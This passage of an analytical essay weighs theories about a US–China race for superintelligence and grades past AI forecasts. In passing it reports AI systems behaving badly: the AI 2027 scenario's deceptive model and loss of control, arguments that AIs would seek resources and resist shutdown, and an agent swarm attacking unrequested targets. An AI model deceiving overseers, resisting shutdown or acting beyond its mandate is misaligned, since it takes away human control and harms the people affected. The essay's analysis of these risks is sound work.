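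In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that Moscow rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to lock in American dominance. They argue that the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other. If that holds for AI, a large American lead would make the agreement Aschenbrenner wants harder to reach.

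Rendall and colleagues also object that Aschenbrenner seems to assume China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and that Washington could then either intimidate Beijing or disarm it with acceptable losses. He also assumes that an American government in the lead would care about safety. He fears that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, but an American monopoly could give a dictator inside the United States the same power.

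"Decisive advantage" also covers several claims, any of which could be true without the others. Karl Mueller of the RAND Corporation lists four in his essay for Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). AGI might provide weapons that no other state can resist, defences that stop even a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, or the means to manipulate a rival's politics. A country with explosive growth but no missile shield would still be vulnerable to a nuclear strike. Better technology doesn't always win limited wars either, as the United States found in Afghanistan before withdrawing in 2021 after twenty years.

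The forecast is hard to test before superintelligence exists, but one early sign is how long rivals take to match each American advance. If the American lead stays at a few months, Washington has little time for safety work and little bargaining power. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds the essay's forecasts for specific dates more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions.

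### Could AI cancel nuclear deterrence?

James Fearon, a political scientist known for his work on why states fight, thinks a lead in AI would not allow one nuclear power to defeat another. If he is right, most of the argument for racing fails. In his chapter for Perry World House, he says nuclear weapons changed politics because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion.

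Fearon compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can win even if it is weaker. On this view, more AI-driven growth or better drones would not let the United States dictate terms to China on anything that Chinese leaders consider vital.

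To escape this situation, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon doubts that AGI could provide either. A first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at the same time, and nobody could rehearse it realistically. An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each of 200 targets would destroy all of them only about 13% of the time, if the failures were independent.

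The defender can also respond. Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion that if AI made the oceans transparent, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. A state facing a perfect missile shield could smuggle small bombs into the enemy's cities, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. Such responses have some precedent, since Russia's worries about American missile defence appear to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield could stop.

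Miles Brundage, in the same collection, takes the opposing view. He thinks that if one state believed another was close to building AI that could neutralise its nuclear deterrent, the pressure to strike first "could become overwhelming", even with incomplete information. (Brundage calls this preemptive war, but the usual term is preventive war, because the attacker would be acting against a future threat.) The superpowers took a long time to develop the concepts, talks and agreements that made the Cold War fairly stable, whereas AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months.

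Pruet and colleagues give an example of how fast this might be. If by 2030 AI made progress in undersea detection ten times faster, the technology would advance by 2040 as much as it otherwise would in a century. The last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines would then be obsolete before it first deployed. Fearon might answer that the navy could still use decoys or lakes, but navies build submarines slowly, and his countermeasures work only if governments adopt them in time.

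Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* quotes a report that likens the advantage of being the only country with superintelligence to that of the Spanish over the Aztecs. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because smallpox and tens of thousands of indigenous allies helped the Spanish conquer the Aztecs.

Fearon objects to such claims because if writers may give AGI any ability that physics allows, they can invent any threat they like and no policy can counter it. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, just as viruses were hard to imagine before modern medicine. They compare people who speculate about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair reason not to dismiss the danger, but if people are that ignorant about superintelligence,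 they also have no grounds for giving the danger a high probability.

Fearon and Brundage could both be right, because Fearon mainly discusses what AI can do and Brundage mainly discusses what leaders may fear. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, but he acknowledges that fear on both sides could make a severe crisis more dangerous.

### When does it pay to attack a rising rival?

Fearon's 1995 paper, *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives a precise model of the argument for preventive war. Because war harms both sides, two states that agree on who would probably win should both prefer a deal that reflects the likely result. One reason such deals fail is that a rising state cannot credibly promise to keep its demands modest once it is stronger. The declining state may therefore attack because it fears the peace terms it would later have to accept, even if it never expects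 the other to invade.

In the model, two states divide something worth 1 a year. Each year the rising state demands a share, and the declining state either accepts or fights. Whoever wins a war keeps everything from then on. The rising state would win a war with probability p₁ this year and p₂ from next year on. The declining state loses c if they fight, and it values each year at a fraction d of the year before.

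If the declining state fights now, it can expect (1 − p₁)/(1 − d) − c. If it waits, the rising state can offer it at most the whole 1 this year. From next year the rising state will demand as much as it can without provoking a war, which leaves the declining state with exactly what it would get by fighting then, (1 − p₂)/(1 − d) − c. Because that comes a year later, its present value is d times as much. Comparing the two options gives Fearon's condition. Attacking now pays if

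d·p₂ − p₁ > c(1 − d)².

Suppose that d is 0.9, so the whole stream of years is worth 10, and that the rising state has a 30% chance of winning a war today.

| Rising state's chance of winning from next year | Attacking now pays if war costs less than |
|---|---|
| 33% | Never pays |
| 35% | 1.5, or 15% of everything at stake |
| 40% or more | 6, or 60% of everything at stake |

A shift of a few percentage points in p₂ takes the declining state from never attacking to attacking unless the war would be extremely costly. Above 40% the limit stays at 6, because the declining state cannot end up with less than nothing. If it waits, it is sure of 1 this year. If it fights, it expects 7 minus the cost. (The condition above holds only while the rising state's later demand is smaller than the whole prize, so the last row uses this simpler comparison.)

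Fearon's model shows how p₂ and c affect the decision, but it does not supply their values, and people who put in different values reach opposite conclusions. *Will Competition over Advanced AI Lead to War*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies his 1995 paper to AI. It puts the chance that a country which develops superintelligence alone would gain a decisive advantage at more than 50%. If a decisive advantage means certain victory, p₂ is above 40%, and the essay concludes that there could be a strong self-interested case for attacking first. Fearon's 2025 chapter implies that p₂ would hardly rise against a nuclear power and that c would remain ruinously high, in which case attacking would never be worthwhile.

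The attacker's losses are just as uncertain as the power shift. Suppose a country that attacked a rival's data centres would lose 1 if the conflict stayed limited and 50 if it became nuclear. If its leader would attack only when the expected loss was below 6, the chance of nuclear war would have to be under about 10%. The leader would therefore attack at an estimate of 5% but not at 15%, and forecasters with excellent records have disagreed about nuclear risk by much more than that. Leaders may also accept more risk than this calculation justifies. AI Frontiers notes that President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even, and he still insisted that the Soviet Union remove its missiles.

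The speed of the change matters too. Powell (2006) showed that the commitment problems Fearon described share one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. In the example, if the rising state's chance of winning goes from 30% to 90% in a single year, attacking is worthwhile at any cost up to 6. If it rises by six points a year for ten years, attacking is worthwhile only up to a cost of 2.4, because the loss each year is smaller and the rising state can offer enough to make up for it. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, is therefore much more dangerous in this model than steady progress to the same point.

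The model fits AI imperfectly. It assumes that war settles the matter permanently, but an attack on data centres would probably only delay a rival that still had its engineers and could buy more chips. It also assumes that both sides know the odds. As the LessWrong essay points out, satellites can show how large a rival's data centres are, but not which algorithms run on them. Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about the pace of progress matter more than the actual pace.

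Fearon was cautious about how much the mechanism explains. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian power, which made them more willing to risk a general war. But they also seem to have hoped that Russia would back down, so he doubts that fear alone caused the war. He also notes that a rising state can have reason to limit its own strength, since this may prevent an attack. The LessWrong essay suggests AI systems that would refuse to help their own government subjugate other countries. But a rival would have to be able to check this, and few governments would hand over their most advanced models for inspection.

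### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang used similar reasoning to argue for stability. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. As Hatz summarises it, if rivals can attack the infrastructure that each needs for its most advanced AI, the threat may deter any state from trying to dominate the others. The means of attack range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres.

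In terms of Fearon's model, Hendrycks and his co-authors think that p₂ is high, because they believe superintelligence would bring dominance, and that c is low, because a state would lose much less through sabotage than through war. With those values, a rival would gain by attacking, so its threat to attack is believable. If the leading state believes the threat, it will not try to build superintelligence, and the attack need never happen. But a small error by either side could lead to an attack.

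They warn, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind a rival. Officials willing to take that risk may seem unlikely to back down over the loss of some data centres. The best argument that sabotage could still deter them is that a government has little reason to gamble on a project that it expects its rivals to wreck before completion.

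The threat of sabotage only deters a bid for AI dominance if rivals can detect the bid in time and stop it. A nuclear missile launch is visible within minutes, and retaliation remains possible after the missiles land. There is no equally clear sign that an AI project has become a bid for dominance, and sabotage is useless once the project succeeds. Rendall and colleagues report that analysts disagree about whether cyberattacks would do enough damage. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over something that looked harmless.

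Brundage suggests a partial remedy. He distinguishes a strike that one state launches out of fear from a penalty that a coalition threatens against any state that breaks agreed safety standards. If the standards were published, a government would know in advance what would provoke an attack, but the United States and China would first have to agree on them.

### Races that begin with talk

Rendall and colleagues place more weight on the security dilemma. A race can start even if neither country wants dominance, as long as each fears that the other might achieve it first. AI makes this fear hard to dispel because governments cannot count AI capabilities as they count planes or missiles. Both sides might then cut back on safety work and hand more military decisions to machines. Two rivals that estimate the balance of power differently might also go to war because each expects to win.

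They do not think this race has properly begun, because they see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, for example by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 to China under certain conditions. China does not seem, at least in public, to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who writes that the story of a Chinese race for dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which stand to gain from weaker regulation.

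This part of their argument is constructivist. Scholars call it "securitisation" when people persuade others to treat a political issue as a security threat, which then justifies exceptional measures. On this view, a chip or a language model becomes a military threat only when governments decide to see it as one. If American leaders keep saying that the two countries are in a race, China may conclude that it has to race too. A change in how governments see each other could also end a rivalry. Koslowski and Kratochwil argued that Gorbachev did this in the Cold War by dropping the rules that sustained it.

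Hatz finds that scholars tend to reject "arms race" as a label for AI competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology, not a particular weapon.

The constructivist account has two weaknesses. It does not predict which description of the rivalry will win, so it gives a forecaster little to work with until the officials have spoken. It also relies on public statements, which are weak evidence of private intentions. A Chinese government that had secretly decided to race would have good reasons not to announce it. Western specialists thought they understood Soviet intentions in 1988, but they did not foresee the end of the Cold War.

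Rendall and colleagues' greatest worry is that people could lose control of superintelligence, in which case neither country would win. They note that the arguments for expecting this resemble neorealism. Neorealists expect states with very different aims to seek power, and many AI researchers similarly expect that an AI system with almost any goal would benefit from gaining resources and from preventing people from switching it off. People and AI might then face their own security dilemma, in which each had a reason to strike first. The parallel is also a reason for some caution about these arguments, since most of the states that neorealism implied would build nuclear weapons did not.

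### Slow diffusion through economies

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding questions whether being first to develop a technology matters much. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity change the balance of power as their use slowly spreads across whole economies. The country that trains enough ordinary engineers to apply them gains most. In Ding's account, the United States pulled ahead around 1900 because it spread machine-based manufacturing widely, although Germany led in the science-based chemical industry.

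This theory implies that the first country to build AGI would gain only a modest advantage, and that the real contest would last for decades. Pruet and colleagues agree that general-purpose technologies have often shaped the balance of power more than particular weapons have. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary they interviewed, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to a person at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Fearon similarly argues in his 2025 chapter that AGI might invent a brilliant drone swarm, but people would still have to build the factories, settle thousands of small design decisions and retrain the army, and many of them would disagree about how.

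Chinese leaders who reasoned like this would have little interest in attacking American laboratories. Mueller thinks they might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, expecting to copy the technology through espionage and then use it better. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that a private company had built.

Ding's critics can object that AI may spread faster than electricity did. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and by early 2026 about one person in ten worldwide was using large AI models, according to Pruet and colleagues. But Pruet and colleagues also note that factory owners at first used electricity only to replace their central source of mechanical power, and that companies may be making similarly limited use of AI. However, AI could do much of the adapting itself, by writing the software and redesigning the workflows that in Ding's account required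 engineers. If so, a lead in the best models might become a lead in adoption much faster than his historical cases suggest.

### One premise and eight forecasts

The arguments have very different implications for what China will do if the United States has a clear lead in AI, as the table shows.

| Argument | China's response to a clear American lead | What would count against the argument |
|---|---|---|
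| Race for dominance (Aschenbrenner) | Accepts a safety regime on American terms | China still refuses after the United States has had superintelligence for some time |
| Balance of power (Waltz) | Builds up its own strength and looks for partners | Most other powers side with the leader and stay there |
| Security dilemma (Rendall and colleagues) | Speeds up and takes more risks with safety | China keeps to its own pace while the United States accelerates |
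| Preventive war (Fearon's model, with high p₂ and low c) | Attacks before the lead pays off | China expects to fall far behind, has a cheap way to attack, and does not |
| Threatened sabotage (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang) | Threatens American data centres, and the United States holds back | The United States openly bids for dominance and nobody interferes |
| Nuclear deterrence (Fearon in 2025) | Makes its nuclear forces harder to find and otherwise carries on | American AI can track every Chinese launcher for months on end |
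| Slow diffusion (Ding) | Copies the technology and concentrates on using it | The leader's economy or army pulls far ahead within a year or two |
| Social construction (Ó hÉigeartaigh) | Depends on how both governments describe the lead | China races whatever Washington says |

A state could combine several of these responses. China could spy on American companies, hide its missiles better and accelerate its own programme in the same year, and most of these writers would then find evidence for their view. The observations in the last column are more useful because they distinguish between the arguments, but several would come too late to help anyone planning for superintelligence.

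A forecaster who knows only that the United States is ahead can therefore say very little about what China will do. The forecaster also needs to know how quickly rivals can copy an advance, how much an attacker would lose and how much power a lead would bring. Pruet and colleagues list several relevant technical questions, including when AI will speed up militarily important science and how much investment each new level of capability requires. AI companies, including OpenAI, where Pruet and colleagues work, could answer some of these questions before anyone else. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the answers.

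Some policy proposals try to avoid choosing between the theories. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to make its AI industry harder to disable and to prepare defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons, rather than concentrate on winning the race or slow it down. These measures would be useful under most of the forecasts in the table. But even this choice is not neutral, because in a security dilemma a rival may regard better defences as preparation for an attack.

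### One story or several worlds

Writers also have to decide how many futures to present. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, presents two. It begins as a single story, told mostly month by month, in which a fictional American company automates AI research, China steals one of its models and the two governments come close to conflict. In late 2027 the company finds signs that its best system is deceiving it and must decide whether to slow down, and the story splits. In one ending people lose control of AI and die, and in the other the United States stays in charge.

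Readers can check a story like this against events because it has dates and details, which is a considerable advantage over a theory with no deadline. But a story this detailed is unlikely to come true as a whole, and its two endings differ much less than the arguments in the table do. Pruet and colleagues group *AI 2027* with *Situational Awareness* as works that examine how a small lead could become a decisive advantage. Neither ending describes a world in which AI spreads slowly and being first hardly matters, so a reader who assigned 50% to each would have ruled out that world without noticing.

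Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman asked in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026 whether AI progress will continue towards superintelligence or level off, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is really racing for the frontier. Two possible answers to each question produce eight worlds. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has also published scenarios ranging from a rapid take-off to a plateau. Governments can use sets of scenarios like these to ask which policies would work in most of the worlds and which would be disastrous in some.

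Such sets of scenarios are useful for planning, but they are not forecasts without probabilities. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 60% chance that progress continues to superintelligence, a 30% chance that breakthroughs are hard to copy and a 40% chance that China is racing. If these were independent, the chance that all three are true, the case that best suits Aschenbrenner's argument, would be about 7%. But they are probably not independent, since China has more reason to race if it cannot copy. If the chance that China races is 70% when the first two are true, the chance of all three rises to about 13%. Calculating the probabilities from three questions also ensures that they add up to 100%, whereas those that Tetlock's foxes gave to detailed scenarios did not.

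Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, give a reason to prepare for several futures even without knowing how probable each one is. American leaders could see many of the trends that led to the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the worst ways those trends could develop. Chorev and Predd recommend debating AI strategies with humility and being ready to change them.

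Even a large set of scenarios can leave something out if they all start from the same kind of question. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, observe that research on advanced AI and war is almost entirely about great powers. They count 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946, and argue that smaller wars could draw in great powers on opposite sides. No proxy war led to war between the superpowers during the Cold War, but they attribute this partly to leaders having hours to decide and being able to deny involvement, and AI may take away both. Outside powers are already involved in the civil war in Sudan, and scenarios built only from questions about Washington and Beijing would miss a great-power war that started there.

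## How have forecasts about AI and geopolitics done so far?

Several groups have checked forecasts about AI against events. People who expected rapid technical progress have mostly been right about its direction but expected it somewhat too soon, while more cautious forecasters expected it too late. Forecasts about governments are scarcer, and their record so far looks worse. In most cases the forecasters graded themselves. Few stated probabilities, so hardly any of the forecasts can be given a Brier score.

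### AI 2027

In February 2026, two of the five people who wrote *AI 2027* compared 15 of its numerical predictions for 2025 with what happened (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). They expressed each result as a pace, where 1 means that events kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. For example, the scenario had a leading AI company reaching a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI took about six months to reach it, which is roughly a third of the forecast pace.

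Overall, they estimated that progress was about 65% as fast as they had forecast. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so they averaged within each category first to keep that subject from dominating. Counting all 15 equally would have given a more favourable 75%. The individual results varied a lot. They had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, to reach 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they had forecast.

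Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the story's descriptive passages to be on pace, including one about impressive but unreliable AI agents. They were wrong about competition between American companies. In the story, the leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but they thought the real lead was two months at most.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, raised the team's estimate to between 70% and 90%. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier one, because the team had dropped some predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores on which progress had been slow.

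The August update also covered the scenario's most important claim about a government so far, that China "wakes up" in mid-2026 and the Communist Party merges the country's AI projects and prioritizes acquiring computing power. The team graded this section as more of a miss, reasoning that they would probably have heard if it had happened. Their forecast of what Chinese companies could do was more accurate. They had placed the best Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, and the gap on a combined index of benchmarks was about four months, though they thought the index probably understated it.

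Kokotajlo uses these grades to adjust his forecasts. If events are following the story at 75% of its speed, he stretches the remaining timeline to match. This makes sense for benchmark scores, which rise along a curve, but less sense for a decision by the Chinese leadership, because a government that has not centralised its AI industry may do so later or never. "Right but early" is also one of the defences Tetlock's experts used for failed forecasts.

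In FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), a forecaster who had worked on the timelines for the original *AI 2027* story, but had found the story farfetched, saw "an unnerving number of parallels" with events. In the story, the leading company sidelines employees who sympathise with AI safety in 2027. FutureSearch counted as a parallel Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's decision in February 2026 to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused some of the Pentagon's terms, a move a federal judge blocked. A stricter grader might object that the Pentagon punished a company rather than individuals, and that the story's government gets on well with the leading company at this stage. FutureSearch answers that OpenAI, which accepted the Pentagon's terms, fits that part better, but with several companies to compare, some resemblance was likely. The forecaster admitted that it is hard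 to measure how accurate a story is, and took the lack of visible Chinese activity as evidence against China playing a major role.

### Aschenbrenner's essay after two years

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* made eight main claims that can be checked now or later. Three were on track in mid-2026. These were that models would outperform college graduates at much knowledge work by 2025 or 2026, that the computing power and efficiency behind them would keep growing at about the same rate, and that investment would accelerate enormously. One claim was wrong. Two have deadlines that have not passed, and two concern a later intelligence explosion and superintelligence. He attached no probabilities to the claims, so these assessments are judgements rather than calculated scores.

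Aschenbrenner was wrong that open models, which anyone can download and run, would fade while the best American companies kept their methods secret. By mid-2026 the best open models, most of them Chinese, were only about three to six months behind the closed American ones, and much cheaper. His defenders can fairly reply that the very best models are still closed. But he also wanted the United States to guard its algorithms and models as state secrets to build a lasting lead, and that plan is much less useful if rivals can match each model within months. The error therefore weakens his argument about power more than a wrong prediction about benchmark scores would.

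Aschenbrenner's clearest forecast about a government is that the United States will start its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Washington has become much more involved in AI, but mainly as a supervisor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Three bills in Congress would give a new regulator power to block dangerous models. None of this is a government project to build AGI, but Aschenbrenner still has time to be proved right.

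### Two longer records

Kokotajlo made earlier predictions in "What 2026 Looks Like", an essay he published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Collier (2026) went through the essay with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Kokotajlo had correctly described how systems that predict text would become chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves before answering, and then agents, and got most of the years about right. He expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots by 2026, and more than a billion did.

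Kokotajlo's predictions about politics and industry were less reliable. He predicted that the United States would restrict chip sales to China in 2024, but it did so in 2022. He expected new chip factories to ease the shortage by 2024, but most of them were delayed. He also expected AI propaganda and censorship to split people with different politics onto separate versions of the internet. He now says he was probably wrong, though he thinks the effect of bots may be large and hard to see. Neither he nor Collier gave the essay a numerical score, and Kokotajlo said his claims about chip factories were not quantitative enough to judge precisely.

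The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has the longest record. Each edition makes about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades those from the previous edition. The report has graded 69 predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half. In July 2026 it sorted the predictions from 2018 to 2024 by topic.

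| Topic | Predictions graded | Score, counting partial hits as half |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 10 | 75% |
| Policy | 6 | 67% |
| Research | 16 | 63% |
| Hardware | 8 | 44% |
| Geopolitics | 4 | 38% |
| Investment | 4 | 38% |

The gap between industry and geopolitics fits the idea that governments are harder to predict than technology, but the geopolitics score rests on only four predictions. If one of the two misses had been a hit, the score would have been 63%, the same as research. Policy predictions, which are also about governments, did well. Policy and geopolitics combined score 55% on ten predictions, against 67% on 26 for industry and research, and a gap that small could easily be chance. The authors also note that they did badly at predicting business deals, so they may be weak at predicting any event that a few people decide, not just international politics.

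Many of the misses were errors of timing. In 2018 the authors predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year. They graded this a miss, and kept that grade even after chips became central to American export controls in 2022. Most of Tetlock's experts judged themselves less strictly. However, the authors give no probabilities and deliberately choose unusual events, so nobody can tell whether 57% is a good score.

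### Forecasters with good records

Superforecasters, who tend to start from base rates, did worse than AI specialists on recent AI progress. The best evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, including superforecasters and subject experts. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that could be scored by mid-2025. It found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall and much better than educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated AI progress and overestimated improvements in climate technology.

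The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group of forecasters had assigned to the scores AI models reached on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

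Scored as yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters' forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.77 and the experts' 0.50. Lower is better, and always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. The comparison is harsh because all three outcomes happened. Still, the superforecasters gave each outcome less than half the probability that the experts did. Past rates of progress were a poor guide because progress sped up.

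The forecasters in a later survey were much more optimistic about AI, and did better on technical questions. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed the predictions that 421 people made for the end of 2025. Most had found the survey through social media or an AI newsletter, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Question | Level when people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
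|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, 1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
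| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecaster would have beaten a rule that always predicts no change on the first six questions, by a wide margin on most of them. The rule would have won on the last question, which was about public opinion. *AI 2027* made the same mistake, and public attention to AI was its biggest predictive error by its team's own account. Both were much better at predicting how fast the technology would improve than how soon the public would worry about it.

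The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and the company raised all three. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% for each.

The survey had no questions about what governments would do. One of the few places where people are forecasting this is a small play-money market on Manifold, *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*. Its users gave a 9% chance that China would nationalise AI research and a 70% chance that the AI 2027 scenario's revenue forecast would come true. The market closes at the end of December 2026.

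### Calls to slow down

In most versions of the AI race story, nobody slows down voluntarily. The company in *AI 2027* does not face the choice of whether to slow down until late 2027, but in September 2026 the head of Anthropic said that AI companies must improve their models more slowly.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for pacing AI development. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian states.

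At the end of November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for a law but rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Anthropic also committed to waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at improving later models. Parekh reports in *AI* (2026) that Anthropic is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

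These events fit quite well with Aschenbrenner's idea of using part of an American lead for safety, since Amodei wants to slow down while keeping chip controls on China. A four-month lead limits how long anyone can wait. If a legal wait of 60 to 90 days delayed progress by that long, it would use up half to three quarters of the lead, and Chinese companies would not have to wait.

Anthropic's own pledge is weak evidence that the race is easing because it is so small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. If Anthropic is six model generations away from dangerous capabilities, as he assumes, the pledged waits would add 84 days in total. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that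 making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he thinks such a slowdown would probably require an agreement with China.

### China's response

China's commerce ministry called the September essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). This fits the security dilemma, because Amodei presented his plan as a safety measure and Chinese officials treated it as a threat. But Amodei had also asked Washington to stop selling powerful chips and chip-making equipment to China, and any theory would have predicted that Chinese officials would resent this. Liu Shaoshan, a Chinese researcher whom Stan quotes, made the constructivist argument that once people describe AI as decisive for national security, an AI company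 stops being an ordinary business and becomes "strategic infrastructure".

On 16 October China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies. Some of the strictest would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve defence or key infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The draft would not affect most AI technology. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft excludes access through websites and apps, and anything developers have already released as open source.

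A neorealist would expect a state to guard technology that adds to its power. Someone who stresses the security dilemma could point out that China proposed its controls after years of American chip controls, and after Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears of cyberattacks and led Chinese companies to seek their own versions. A follower of Jeffrey Ding could point to the exemptions, which let Chinese companies keep spreading their products abroad. According to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026), the revision is routine management of the technology trade and not directed at any country. The 40 technologies do include solar power and biomedicine, which have little to do with a race to superintelligence.

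In September, a month before the draft, the two governments also set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. This fits the liberal view that institutions help rivals cooperate, but the race could still continue. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, and the Cold War lasted another quarter of a century.

| Event in 2026 | Theory it fits | Why it is weak evidence |
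|---|---|---|
| Amodei calls for slower progress and continued chip controls | Race for dominance | One company's plan is not government policy |
| China's commerce ministry condemns the plan | Security dilemma | Chinese officials object to chip controls anyway |
| The two governments open an incident channel | Liberal institutions | Rivals often talk while they compete |
| China drafts controls on AI exports | Balance of power, security dilemma | China also revises its export list for ordinary trade reasons |
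| China has not visibly merged its AI projects | Slow diffusion, social construction | It could be doing so in secret, or do so later |

Bayes' theorem shows how little any of these events should change people's minds. Suppose a reader is equally confident in two theories. One implies a 60% chance that China would propose export controls in 2026, and the other a 50% chance. After the announcement, the reader's confidence in the first theory should rise from 50% to about 55%. If the theories had implied chances of 90% and 10%, it should have risen to 90%. Nobody had published figures like these for the draft controls or for the end of the Cold War.

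## How can theory be combined with base rates?

A forecaster in 1985 who ignored theory and counted past cases would also have failed to foresee the peaceful break-up of the Soviet Union. But they would have given it a low probability rather than none, and could have raised that probability as evidence came in. Forecasters can use the same method to get a starting estimate of the risk of war between the United States and China, then adjust it for what theories about AI imply.

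### What a count would have shown in 1985

At the end of 1985, no nuclear superpower had ever dissolved. A forecaster estimating the chance that the Soviet Union would break up with little bloodshed by the end of 1991 would therefore have needed looser reference classes.

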